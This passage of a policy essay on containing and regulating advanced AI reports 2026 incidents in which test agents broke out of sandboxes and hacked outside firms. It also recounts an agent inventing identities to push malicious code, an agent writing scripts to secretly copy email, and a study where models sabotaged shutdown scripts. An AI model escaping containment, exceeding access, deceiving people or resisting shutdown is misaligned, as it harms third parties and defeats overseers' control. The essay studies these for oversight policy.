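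A limit on an AI's network access is fairly easy to check in principle. An inspector can try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox and read the records of what has passed in and out. In 2026 several developers and one government learned how well their own network limits had worked.

The attack on Hugging Face began in a sandbox with an indirect route to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they could install software through an internal service that had some. In late May, an agent in a training run used that service to get online. An internal team noticed, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know what that team had seen.

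Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool gave another warning on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the hacking test did not need to stop. After the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its tests, and by 8 July the agents were online again.

Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face's servers and an application belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, 54 days after the first unintended connection, and its staff linked the two events the next day.

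The test gave agents an unusually strong incentive to get past the barrier. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents rarely gave up, so those that could not solve their tasks had a reason to look for answers elsewhere. Developers could remove some of this incentive with little effort by dropping impossible tasks or rewarding agents for stopping.

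In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic says it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, about 1 in 23,500, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs affected three organisations. The tests involved Irregular, an outside testing company. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

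Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so when they came across real systems, they mostly treated those systems as part of the exercise. The false assurance about internet access made the harm more likely. In one run, malicious software that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything.

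Meta and Google had the same problem with the same tester, Irregular. On 5 August, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Meta blamed a "misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement that Willison reproduced (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026).

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that one of them shared its name with a fictional company in the test, and that the model guessed a password. Irregular told the affected laboratories about the fault in late July, but Google confirmed the hacks only on 18 September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal. Google said it had no need to announce them because Gemini had stopped itself each time and the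 safety checks had worked, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different kind of failure. It had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks. In ten of them, agents took 19 actions in total against real people and organisations. One agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of actual harm.

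Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions outside the test's scope, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3 per cent). These are small numbers, and the instructions in some runs wrongly implied that the task could not be solved within the rules. AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

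| Tester | Intended barrier | What happened to it | Scale | How it came to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, May to July | Sandbox with no general internet access | Agents got through it using unknown flaws | About 1,200 agents on the message board, by METR's count; Hugging Face and other outside systems entered | Hugging Face detected an intrusion; an OpenAI alert followed |
| Anthropic, from April | No internet connection | The connection was open by mistake | 6 of 141,006 runs; 3 organisations | Anthropic reviewed old records in July |
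| Google, May | No internet connection | The connection was open by mistake | 3 companies | Irregular told laboratories in July; a newspaper asked in September |
| Meta, disclosed in August | No internet connection | The connection was open by mistake | 1 company | Meta announced it after Anthropic's disclosure |
| AISI, July | Sandbox protecting AISI's other systems, with internet access allowed | It held | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | Monitoring flagged unusual traffic |

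### Open doors and broken walls

Three of these five cases had no sound barrier, so they can't show whether one would hold. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped expose the fault sooner. A law could require that check and a signed record of who made it. One vendor's error affected three of the largest developers, so regulators should inspect the testing companies too.

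The AISI case supports a separate rule on internet access. The sandbox worked, and Scientific American also reported that no agent broke out, but it protected only AISI. The institute now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default.

OpenAI's case comes closest to showing a well-designed barrier fail. The company had tested the sandbox, and the agents overcame it by combining flaws that nobody had known about. But OpenAI had connected the sandbox to a service with its own route to the internet, and it carried on after warnings. A stricter design might have stopped these agents. Some critics of the industry attribute many of the year's incidents to the companies' own security lapses, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

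A second OpenAI escape is therefore more worrying. On 20 September, after two months of security work, another agent reached the internet from a training sandbox. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reported that the security upgrades had proved insufficient. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reported that ending the run took two and a half hours, which is long enough for an agent to do a great deal. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause the relevant activity unless they could show within 30 minutes of a severe alert that the alert was false. That limit isn't directly comparable with the two and a half hours, since the 30 minutes start when staff receive the alert.

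Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the July attack a "significant loss of control". Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* also cites a United Nations panel, which defines loss of control as being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI stopped the agents once it understood what they were doing, but it had failed to constrain them, and for weeks the people in charge didn't know that. A network limit therefore needs an alarm that works even when the barrier has failed, and someone with the authority to act on it immediately.

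Strict isolation is expensive and slows research. After the July attack, OpenAI paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the other workloads one at a time. OpenAI says meeting the new standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Few companies will accept this if their competitors don't, so the law should require isolation, at least for tests of hacking ability.

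### Tests and ordinary use

All five incidents in the table happened in evaluations or training, where developers had reduced the safeguards that customers' versions carry. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same hacking test when they ran with the instructions and supporting software used in ChatGPT. Anthropic also says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. Both companies were assessing their own products and already knew what to look for, so their findings probably overstate the safeguards' effectiveness somewhat. The difference is still large enough that the rate in AISI's tests is a poor forecast for office software.

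Models have also acted in unintended ways during tasks that were not dangerous. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was looking up public spending on medicines. The Associated Press reported that in July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The police system marked the tip as spam. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them.

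The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, argues that personal agents could recreate the conditions of the July attack outside a laboratory. OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared software store, and deployed agents similarly share email, chat channels and documents. Green is arguing by analogy, and no comparable outbreak among customers' agents is known. His argument does reveal a weakness in network limits, because an assistant without access to email or documents is safer but useless for much of the work people buy it for.

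### Choosing who may use it

Limiting who can use a model is often less disruptive than disconnecting it, because the model can stay connected while the developer refuses most customers. The developer checks each applicant's identity and purpose, gives approved accounts access and monitors their use.

OpenAI set its own limits on access to GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The general public would get a restricted version, which OpenAI warned might sometimes block legitimate work. Only a small group of testers would get the strongest functions at first. OpenAI planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders who want to find and repair flaws before attackers use them.

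The scheme restricts functions without removing the skill from the model. The same parameters can serve both groups, with filters and training meant to keep ordinary users away from the dangerous part. If a filter fails or somebody steals an approved account, the limit fails with it. It also gets weaker as the list grows. If each approved organisation independently has a chance *p* of a leak or a stolen account in a year, then with *n* organisations:

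chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the chance is 1 per cent for each organisation, the chance for at least one is about 18 per cent with 20 organisations and over 99 per cent with 500. OpenAI has a strong reason to give more organisations access, because it sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). Defenders also have a reasonable case for wider access, since attackers may soon get similar tools elsewhere.

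OpenAI chose the testers and can change the list at any time. The Commerce Department briefly imposed a similar limit in June, when it allowed only named organisations to use Anthropic's Mythos 5. A law could combine the two approaches by letting companies choose their users according to published criteria and requiring them to show inspectors the user list and access records. Officials can check those records quite easily as long as the model stays on the developer's computers.

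Limiting who may use a model guards against misuse but does little to stop the model from exceeding an honest user's instructions. AISI was about as trustworthy as a user can be, yet Mythos 5 invented identities on AISI's computers to deceive a stranger. Associated Press reports that Anthropic's later review found the model very hard to turn away from the attack, even after the company told it that it was dealing with real people. For a superintelligent system, a short list of approved users would be a sensible precaution against criminals, but it would not prevent loss of control.

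### Nuclear weapons

The strictest limits on fields of use concern decisions that people think a machine should never make. Congress included one in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. The section makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action, but it contains no penalty. A 2023 bill from Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, would have gone further by barring federal money for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

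This field is unusually well suited to a limit because the government owns the command system, decides which software goes into it and has no customers to satisfy. The details are secret, so it is harder for anyone else to check that the limit is being followed. Members of the congressional armed services committees can ask about it in closed hearings, but the public has to trust what it is told.

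A human can make the final decision and still depend on a machine for everything that leads up to it. If an AI system reports that missiles are on their way and ranks the possible responses, a president with a few minutes to decide may have little basis for disagreeing, even though the launch would still involve human action. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decisions as well as executing them. That wording addresses reliance on AI before the decision better than a requirement only for human action in the launch, but it was the policy of one administration.

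### Europe's list of uses

The EU's AI Act has the most developed set of limits on what AI may be used for. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned using AI to score people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, to infer employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons, or to predict from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime. It also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack. Even then, they normally need prior permission from a judge or an independent authority. The maximum fine for a prohibited use is €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

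A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, added bans, effective 2 December, on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The Act permits a second group of uses, which it calls "high-risk", subject to conditions. They include safety components of critical infrastructure, decisions about hiring and credit, and many tools for police, courts and border control. The maker of such a system must manage its risks, keep technical records and design it so people can oversee it. The organisation using it must assign competent staff to that oversight and keep the system's logs. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but the omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

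The example company puts its model on sale on 20 September 2027. Because of the delay, a European electricity company could use the model to help control its network for ten weeks without the high-risk duties applying. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it has no rule on nuclear weapons.

National authorities do most of the checking. Unlike investigators of secret training runs, they know which organisations to inspect and where to find them, such as hospitals, power stations and police forces. Inspectors can ask what software an organisation uses and who can override it. They don't need to understand the model's parameters to see whether anyone is monitoring its output.

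### A product with no fixed purpose

These rules suit a product with a specific purpose better than a general-purpose model. A company that makes software to control a dam knows that it is regulated, but the developer of a language model may not know that a customer has connected the model to a dam. A request to summarise pressure readings looks much the same whether it comes from a dam or a school science project.

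Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a customer who changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider. This makes the party that knows about the new use responsible for it. But the customer may be unable to carry out some duties, such as documenting how the model was trained, without the developer's help. The Act requires the original provider to cooperate in some circumstances, unless that provider has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A cautious developer may therefore forbid such uses in its terms of service, leaving the customer without help it may need to comply.

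Remote access similarly separates the site where a model runs from the places it affects. The example company's Texas data centre could pass every inspection while a police force in a country with no rules on policing used the model running there. Texan inspectors could establish where the chips were, but only the company's account records would show who was using them. A site licence should therefore require the operator to keep those records and, for the most dangerous functions, to refuse customers it cannot identify.

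Publishing a model's parameters removes most of the remaining control over where it runs and what it can reach. The developer no longer controls the building that houses the model, its network connection or who uses it, and a licence that forbids certain uses restrains only people who intend to obey it. The remaining option is to regulate the organisations that use the model.

| Limit | Who can check it | While the developer hosts the model | After the parameters are public |
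| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Site | Inspectors of licensed facilities | Checkable, if copies cannot leave | Only for uses that need a large data centre |
| Network | The operator and outside testers | Checkable, but flaws may remain unknown | Only where an organisation is open to inspection |
| User | The developer, or officials with access to its records | Checkable, apart from shared or stolen accounts | No longer possible |
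| Field of use | Regulators of hospitals, utilities, police and armed forces | Checkable at the organisation using it | Still checkable there, but not among private users |

For today's models, limits that apply where a model is used are probably the most worthwhile, because they work regardless of who built the model or how the user obtained it. A power company can lawfully buy any model and still have to keep a person in charge of the switches. But such a rule depends on the model staying within its assigned job. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were never approved for use on its servers.

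A superintelligent system would have to be confined before anyone used it, so confinement would depend almost entirely on site and network limits during development. Inspectors can check those limits most directly, but in September one of them failed at a company that had spent two months improving it. Lawmakers who rely on confinement should plan for its failure and decide beforehand who can order the machines disconnected.

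## Banning superintelligence and ordering systems shut down

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would let a new Department of Artificial Intelligence order a dangerous system disconnected. It would also make superintelligence illegal, so officials would not have to judge whether a particular superintelligent system was safe enough to keep running. A government could adopt either measure without the other. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that required developers to be able to shut their models down but did not ban superintelligence.

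### From a statement to a bill

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who had worked for Presidents Obama and Biden. The statement attracted such a mixed group partly because its demand was only a sentence long and did not specify who would enforce the prohibition or decide when scientists agreed.

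An earlier bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which cited the statement, would have stopped companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law. That would have slowed the growth in computing power, but companies could have kept training models in their existing data centres.

On 3 September 2026, Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence, which he and Casar introduced on 23 September. Axios called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* mistakenly gives 3 September as the date of introduction.

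The Act's ban would be permanent, whereas the signatories of the 2025 statement would lift theirs once two conditions were met. Any later Congress could repeal the Act's ban by an ordinary vote, so the two proposals differ less in practice than they appear to. Under a conditional ban, judges might have to decide whether scientists had reached a consensus.

### What the Act would do

The ban would cover developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It would therefore reach people who obtained somebody else's system or passed it on. The Act would also restrict systems with certain dangerous abilities. In the sponsors' press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, Casar says it would immediately halt abilities such as developing biochemical weapons.

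A pause would apply to less capable systems. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that it would cover work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, roughly the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. The pause would start immediately and last until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Each advanced system would also need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Officials could refuse a charter to keep a reckless company out of the industry, or refuse approval to stop one bad model from a company they otherwise trusted.

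The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage of their life cycle, with advice from a board of AI experts. It could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system and the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands.

Removing an ability is the hardest of these to check. Current methods often suppress an ability without erasing it, and researchers have repeatedly restored supposedly removed knowledge with a little further training. An official who ordered a modification would therefore need testers to try to restore the ability before the system went back into use.

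According to Tom's Guide, certain company decision-makers, and individuals acting outside a company, could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless violations. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended to build a superintelligent system. The sponsors compare the sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, though the federal penalty for making an atomic weapon without authority is harsher, with a minimum of 25 years.

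Companies could lose their authorisation to operate, which would shut them out of the industry. The worst offenders would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. Courts could also order the forfeiture of intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation. Governments usually auction the cars and boats they seize, but auctioning a model's parameters would be a mistake, and keeping them would leave the government in possession of what it had banned.

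Suppose the Act became law on 1 April 2027. The example company would be 31 days into its training run and would have used about 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, nine times the limit. It would have to stop training, but the partly trained model would still be on its servers. A pause needs a rule for partly trained models, because a thief could steal one and finish the training elsewhere. It also needs an exception for security repairs to models that people are already using.

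### When the pause would end

The length of the pause would depend largely on how quickly the department could hire. A cabinet secretary needs Senate confirmation, and the scientists the department wanted could earn far more at the companies it regulated. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013. A similar dispute over the AI department could extend the pause for years without anyone voting to extend it.

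A president who wanted to end the pause could fill the posts quickly and issue weak rules. The stated conditions do not require anyone to show that advanced AI has become safer. Developers would at least have an unusual reason to help their own regulator get started, since they could not resume work until it had.

Research would continue during the pause. If training efficiency tripled each year, after two years a developer could legally build a model about as capable as one that takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP today. This is probably an overestimate, because some of the efficiency gains depend on large training runs. The rules on dangerous abilities might also apply to such a model even though the pause would not.

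Companies could also keep buying chips during the pause, so the first training runs after it might be far larger than the last ones before it. Regulators would then face a sudden jump in capability when they had the least experience. The department could reduce this danger by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps.

### Votes in Washington

Congress has not acted on the bill, which was still in committee according to Tom's Guide. The November elections did not change its immediate prospects, because the current Republican-controlled Congress sits until 3 January 2027. Unfinished bills lapse on that date, so Sanders would have to reintroduce his in the new Congress.

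He and Casar said it should be a top priority for Democrats if they retook both chambers, according to Common Dreams. Even then, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump could veto this one. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of each chamber. Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". The ban therefore has little chance before January 2029 unless he changes his mind or many Republicans defy him.

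Ambitious bills can still help weaker ones pass. A senator who finds a permanent ban too extreme may be willing to vote for emergency shutdown powers, which would have looked radical a few years ago.

### Sobel's bill in Britain

Alex Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill is intended to prevent superintelligence "within the UK and beyond", as Pinsent Masons puts it. It would ban superintelligence, create criminal offences, control precursors, and require the British government to seek a global ban.

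The controls would apply well before anyone had built a superintelligent system. For instance, a company could commit an offence by trying to materially improve its model's skill at cyberattacks. Ministers would write much of the detail in regulations, whereas the American bill would immediately pause all work above a stated amount of computation. The British approach is more precise in principle, but it would give little protection until the regulations were ready.

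A duty to seek a global ban requires ministers only to try, so they could fulfil it without persuading a single country. British courts are also very reluctant to supervise diplomacy. MPs could still use the duty to ask ministers every few months what they had done about it.

Sobel's bill will probably not become law. It is a private member's bill, introduced by a backbench MP without the government's sponsorship, and Pinsent Masons notes that such bills very rarely pass because Parliament has little time for them. The Commons normally sets aside 13 Fridays a session for them, opponents can talk until the time runs out, and unfinished bills lapse when the session ends. Some important laws began this way, including the Abortion Act of 1967, but the government gave that one extra time.

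If the bill did pass, it would affect at least one major laboratory, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. But the company could move the affected work to California, so a British ban alone might do more to relocate the development of superintelligent systems than to prevent it.

### Stopping a system without a ban

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers, before training a covered model, to have the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. Their written safety protocols would have had to explain when they would use it. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model itself and any covered modified versions that the developer controlled. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off a customer.

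SB 1047 would have left the decision to shut down a model mainly to its developer, although the attorney general could have asked a court to intervene. It would also have required developers to consider how an abrupt shutdown might affect critical infrastructure. A hospital or an electricity company that relies on a model needs a way to operate without it, and a regulator that has not checked for one may hesitate to order a shutdown. California's later law, SB 53, contains no shutdown requirement.

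In July 2026 Representative Ted Lieu proposed a graded system, with responses ranging from a slowdown to a full stop. Grading makes officials more likely to act early, because an official whose only choice is to switch off a product used by millions may wait to be certain, and by then it may be too late. The table illustrates one possible scale and is not a summary of Lieu's bill.

| Order | What the developer must do | Evidence needed | Review |
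| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow down | Limit the system's speed and the number of copies | A serious change in behaviour that nobody can explain | Within a week |
| Disconnect | Cut outside connections but let investigators study the system | Credible signs that it has exceeded its permitted access | Within three days |
| Stop | End all training and use, and seal the parameters | A confirmed loss of control or imminent serious harm | By a judge within three days |
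| Destroy | Delete every copy | Proof in court that the system is illegal or cannot be held safely | Before the order takes effect |

Slowing an agent down is useful because it gives people more time to read its records. At a tenth of its normal speed, an agent needs ten hours to do an hour's work. If a system is capable of serious harm in a few minutes, however, officials should start by disconnecting it.

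Destruction belongs at the end of the scale because it is irreversible and eliminates evidence. METR could not question the main model behind the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. Investigators may need a sealed copy of a system to find out what went wrong, and a court may need one to decide whether the system was illegal. But a thief could steal a sealed copy, so the case for keeping one gets weaker as the system gets more dangerous.

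### Who gives the order, and on what evidence

American safety law already has two models for emergency orders. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order everyone out of the affected area immediately, and the mine's owner can contest the order afterwards. An inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which covers most other workplaces, can only ask the employer to remove the danger, and the agency has to go to federal court if the employer refuses.

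For short orders to shut down advanced AI, the better model is the mine inspector's power to act without first going to a judge. OpenAI took two and a half hours to end the run in which an agent escaped in September, and many courts would take longer than that to find a judge. The operator's own staff should be able to stop a system even faster, without waiting for management or the government. The government should have to justify any extension of a short order to a judge, because a company may not survive having its main product shut off for a month.

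A simple rule shows how much evidence a short order needs:

order a stop if: chance of the harm × size of the harm > cost of the stop

Suppose stopping a model for a day costs its developer and customers a total of $30 million. If an accident would cause $1 billion in damage, and a one-day stop would prevent it, the order is worth giving when the chance of the accident exceeds 3 per cent. If the stop has to last 30 days and costs $900 million, the chance would have to exceed 90 per cent. Officials should therefore be able to order a brief stop on fairly weak evidence but should need much better evidence to prolong it.

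Like Posner's cost-benefit figures, the rule is unreliable when the harm is extremely large and extremely unlikely. An official who values human extinction at $600 trillion could justify stopping a system at a cost of $30 million if the chance of extinction were one in 20 million, and nobody can estimate chances that small. A law should instead list the kinds of evidence that permit an order, such as an unauthorised connection or tampering with monitoring.

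Some of the evidence for a shutdown order would have to come from the developer, which may want to keep its product running. Officials should be able to treat missing or altered records as grounds for a temporary stop, because otherwise a company could avoid a shutdown by collecting less information about its own systems.

### Copies that an order does not reach

A developer can fairly easily stop a model that runs only on its own computers. Anthropic showed this in June, when it switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every customer after receiving the Commerce Department's letter. If cloud companies also host the model, the regulator must send each of them the same order, so it needs a current list of everyone who holds the parameters.

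A shutdown order can also arrive too late to stop a system from copying itself, so it is no substitute for limits on outgoing data. A one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. In the two and a half hours OpenAI needed in September, a system with that connection and access to its own parameters could have sent out 11 complete copies. There is no sign that the agent tried this.

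SB 1047's shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled. This was a reasonable concession to developers of open-weight models, who cannot shut down copies on other people's machines. The Sanders-Casar bill goes further because it would also forbid people to acquire or distribute a superintelligent system. Prosecutors could use that ban against a company with a data centre full of copies, but they would struggle to find private users and could do little about copies abroad.

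The system may also interfere with the order. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. Several models sabotaged the shutdown script so that they could finish, some even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The test was artificial, and the models may have been confused about which instruction took priority. Even so, a shutdown mechanism should be somewhere the system can't alter it, such as a switch on the power supply, and staff should rehearse using it.

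### The argument for a ban

Supporters of a ban argue first that a company could build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. Sanders's office points to the incidents of 2026, in which models from several developers entered outside systems without permission. Those models were far from superintelligent, and several got out because of human mistakes that better engineering could prevent. But the incidents show that the leading companies sometimes fail to contain weaker systems, which is a bad sign for their ability to contain stronger ones.

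If sceptics are right to doubt that superintelligence is close, a ban on superintelligence alone would impose almost no burden for years, because there would be nothing to prohibit. The Sanders-Casar bill would impose a greater burden, since its pause and its rules on dangerous abilities would affect systems that already exist or soon will. Someone who thinks superintelligence is 30 years away could sensibly support the ban and oppose the pause.

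The argument also depends on the possibility that a failure would be permanent. *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea*, Inside Telecom's summary of another article's case against a ban, instead recommends incident monitoring and audits for high-risk systems. Gradual regulation like this works only if people can learn from one accident in time to prevent the next.

A licensing rule that required proof of safety would, for now, forbid the same systems as a ban, because nobody can yet supply that proof. But under a licensing law, an official could approve the first superintelligent system, possibly when pressed hard by a company that had spent billions on it, while Congress would have to vote in public to lift a ban. This is the best argument for a ban over licensing, although it also means that Congress might leave the ban in place long after scientists had learned how to prove such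 systems safe.

Some people building these systems support the ban. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety systems at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path, the Los Angeles Times reported.

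These statements deserve attention because the employees know the technology well and took some professional risk in speaking. The statements do not show what most of their colleagues think, since people who agreed with the bill chose to sign. Scholz also said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which fits the conditional prohibition of October 2025 better than a permanent one.

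Sanders says he would rather be called an alarmist than a father or grandfather "asleep at the wheel", according to Common Dreams. This explains why he would act on uncertain evidence, but not how much a country should give up by doing so.

### What a ban would cost

A superintelligent system that people could control might cure diseases that researchers have struggled with for decades. Suppose it would save ten million lives a year, and that a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive today. Delaying the system by a year would be worthwhile if the delay reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.13 percentage points (10 million ÷ 8 billion). A 50-year delay would have to reduce that chance by more than 6 points.

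These figures are invented, but the comparison is useful. People who think the danger is substantial and that a few years of research would reduce it should favour a delay. They should become less willing to extend it as the years pass, unless the research shows that the danger is still high. The comparison leaves out people not yet born, and including them would considerably strengthen the case for caution.

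Supporters can reply that narrower systems could provide many of the same benefits. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the shapes of proteins and can do nothing else. This reply is persuasive for specialised science, where researchers already have good data and a clear question. It is weaker if the most valuable discoveries need a system that can reason across many fields, because such a system would be closer to what the Act forbids.

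Opponents also say that Congress can't ban something it can't clearly identify. Inside Telecom reports the argument that superintelligence is an evolving form of knowledge and can no more be banned than mathematics. Ideas can't be banned, but the Act targets people who build and run systems, and inspectors can look for the chips and electricity those systems use.

The vague definition is a more serious problem for lawful companies. If its managers could go to prison, a developer would avoid building any system that the definition might cover, including some harmless ones. Advance rulings could help. A company would describe a planned system to the department, which would give a binding answer on whether it was legal, much as taxpayers can ask the Internal Revenue Service about a transaction before they complete it.

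### Rivals abroad and research at home

Inside Telecom also reports the criticism that a ban would be "unilateral disarmament", because American companies would stop while Chinese ones continued, and the United States could lose military and economic power that it might never recover. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar responds that the country should pursue international agreements, as it did during the Cold War. The Act would make it American policy to pursue such agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls.

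Much of this dispute depends on whether the first country to build a superintelligent system could control it, a question both sides sometimes skip. If that country could control it, coming second might be disastrous. If nobody could, the first country would gain nothing, and the United States would have no reason to hurry even if China did.

A rival could still gain by stopping just short of superintelligence. Highly capable systems that remained under control would be valuable for cyber defence, weapons design and ordinary business, and the Act's rules on dangerous abilities would deny some of them to American companies. The objection is therefore stronger against the Act's list of warning signs than against the ban itself. Congress could partly address it by letting closely supervised defensive work continue during negotiations.

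The list creates a similar problem for safety researchers. To study deception or resistance to shutdown, they sometimes train a model to behave that way and then test whether they can detect or correct the behavior. A flat ban on systems with those traits could make such experiments illegal, which would make it harder to learn whether superintelligence could ever be made safe.

The federal law against biological weapons exempts protective and other peaceful research. A ban on superintelligent AI would need a tighter exemption, because nearly every developer could describe its work as safety research. The department could license each experiment separately, keep it small and isolated, and require the researchers to delete the model afterward. It could also forbid anyone to use the model in a product, which would remove most of the reason to abuse the exemption.

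## Agencies, penalties and courts

A department that licensed dangerous AI experiments one at a time would need staff who could tell a careful experiment from a reckless one, penalties that developers feared, and courts willing to uphold its decisions. The United States has many of the leading developers, but its main testing office has little money and no power over them. The EU has strong powers but a fairly small staff.

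### Three offices

Congress gives the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, $10 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* estimates that CAISI has about $15 million this year, including part of a government loan. At $250,000 per employee in pay and overheads, $10 million would cover 40 people, with nothing left for computers. Using AI models at full price for 25 inquiries like METR's into the Hugging Face attack would also cost the entire $10 million.

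CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026), and the head of CAISI's parent institute has filled in since. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials have since been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026).

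The Associated Press estimates that the UK AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's annual budget, which implies around $80 million for the British institute. It also has more than three times the staff. The difference shows in the safety documents published by OpenAI for GPT-5.6 and by Anthropic for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI, Transformer reports. CAISI may have passed on findings privately, but outsiders cannot check. Neither office can compel a developer to do anything.

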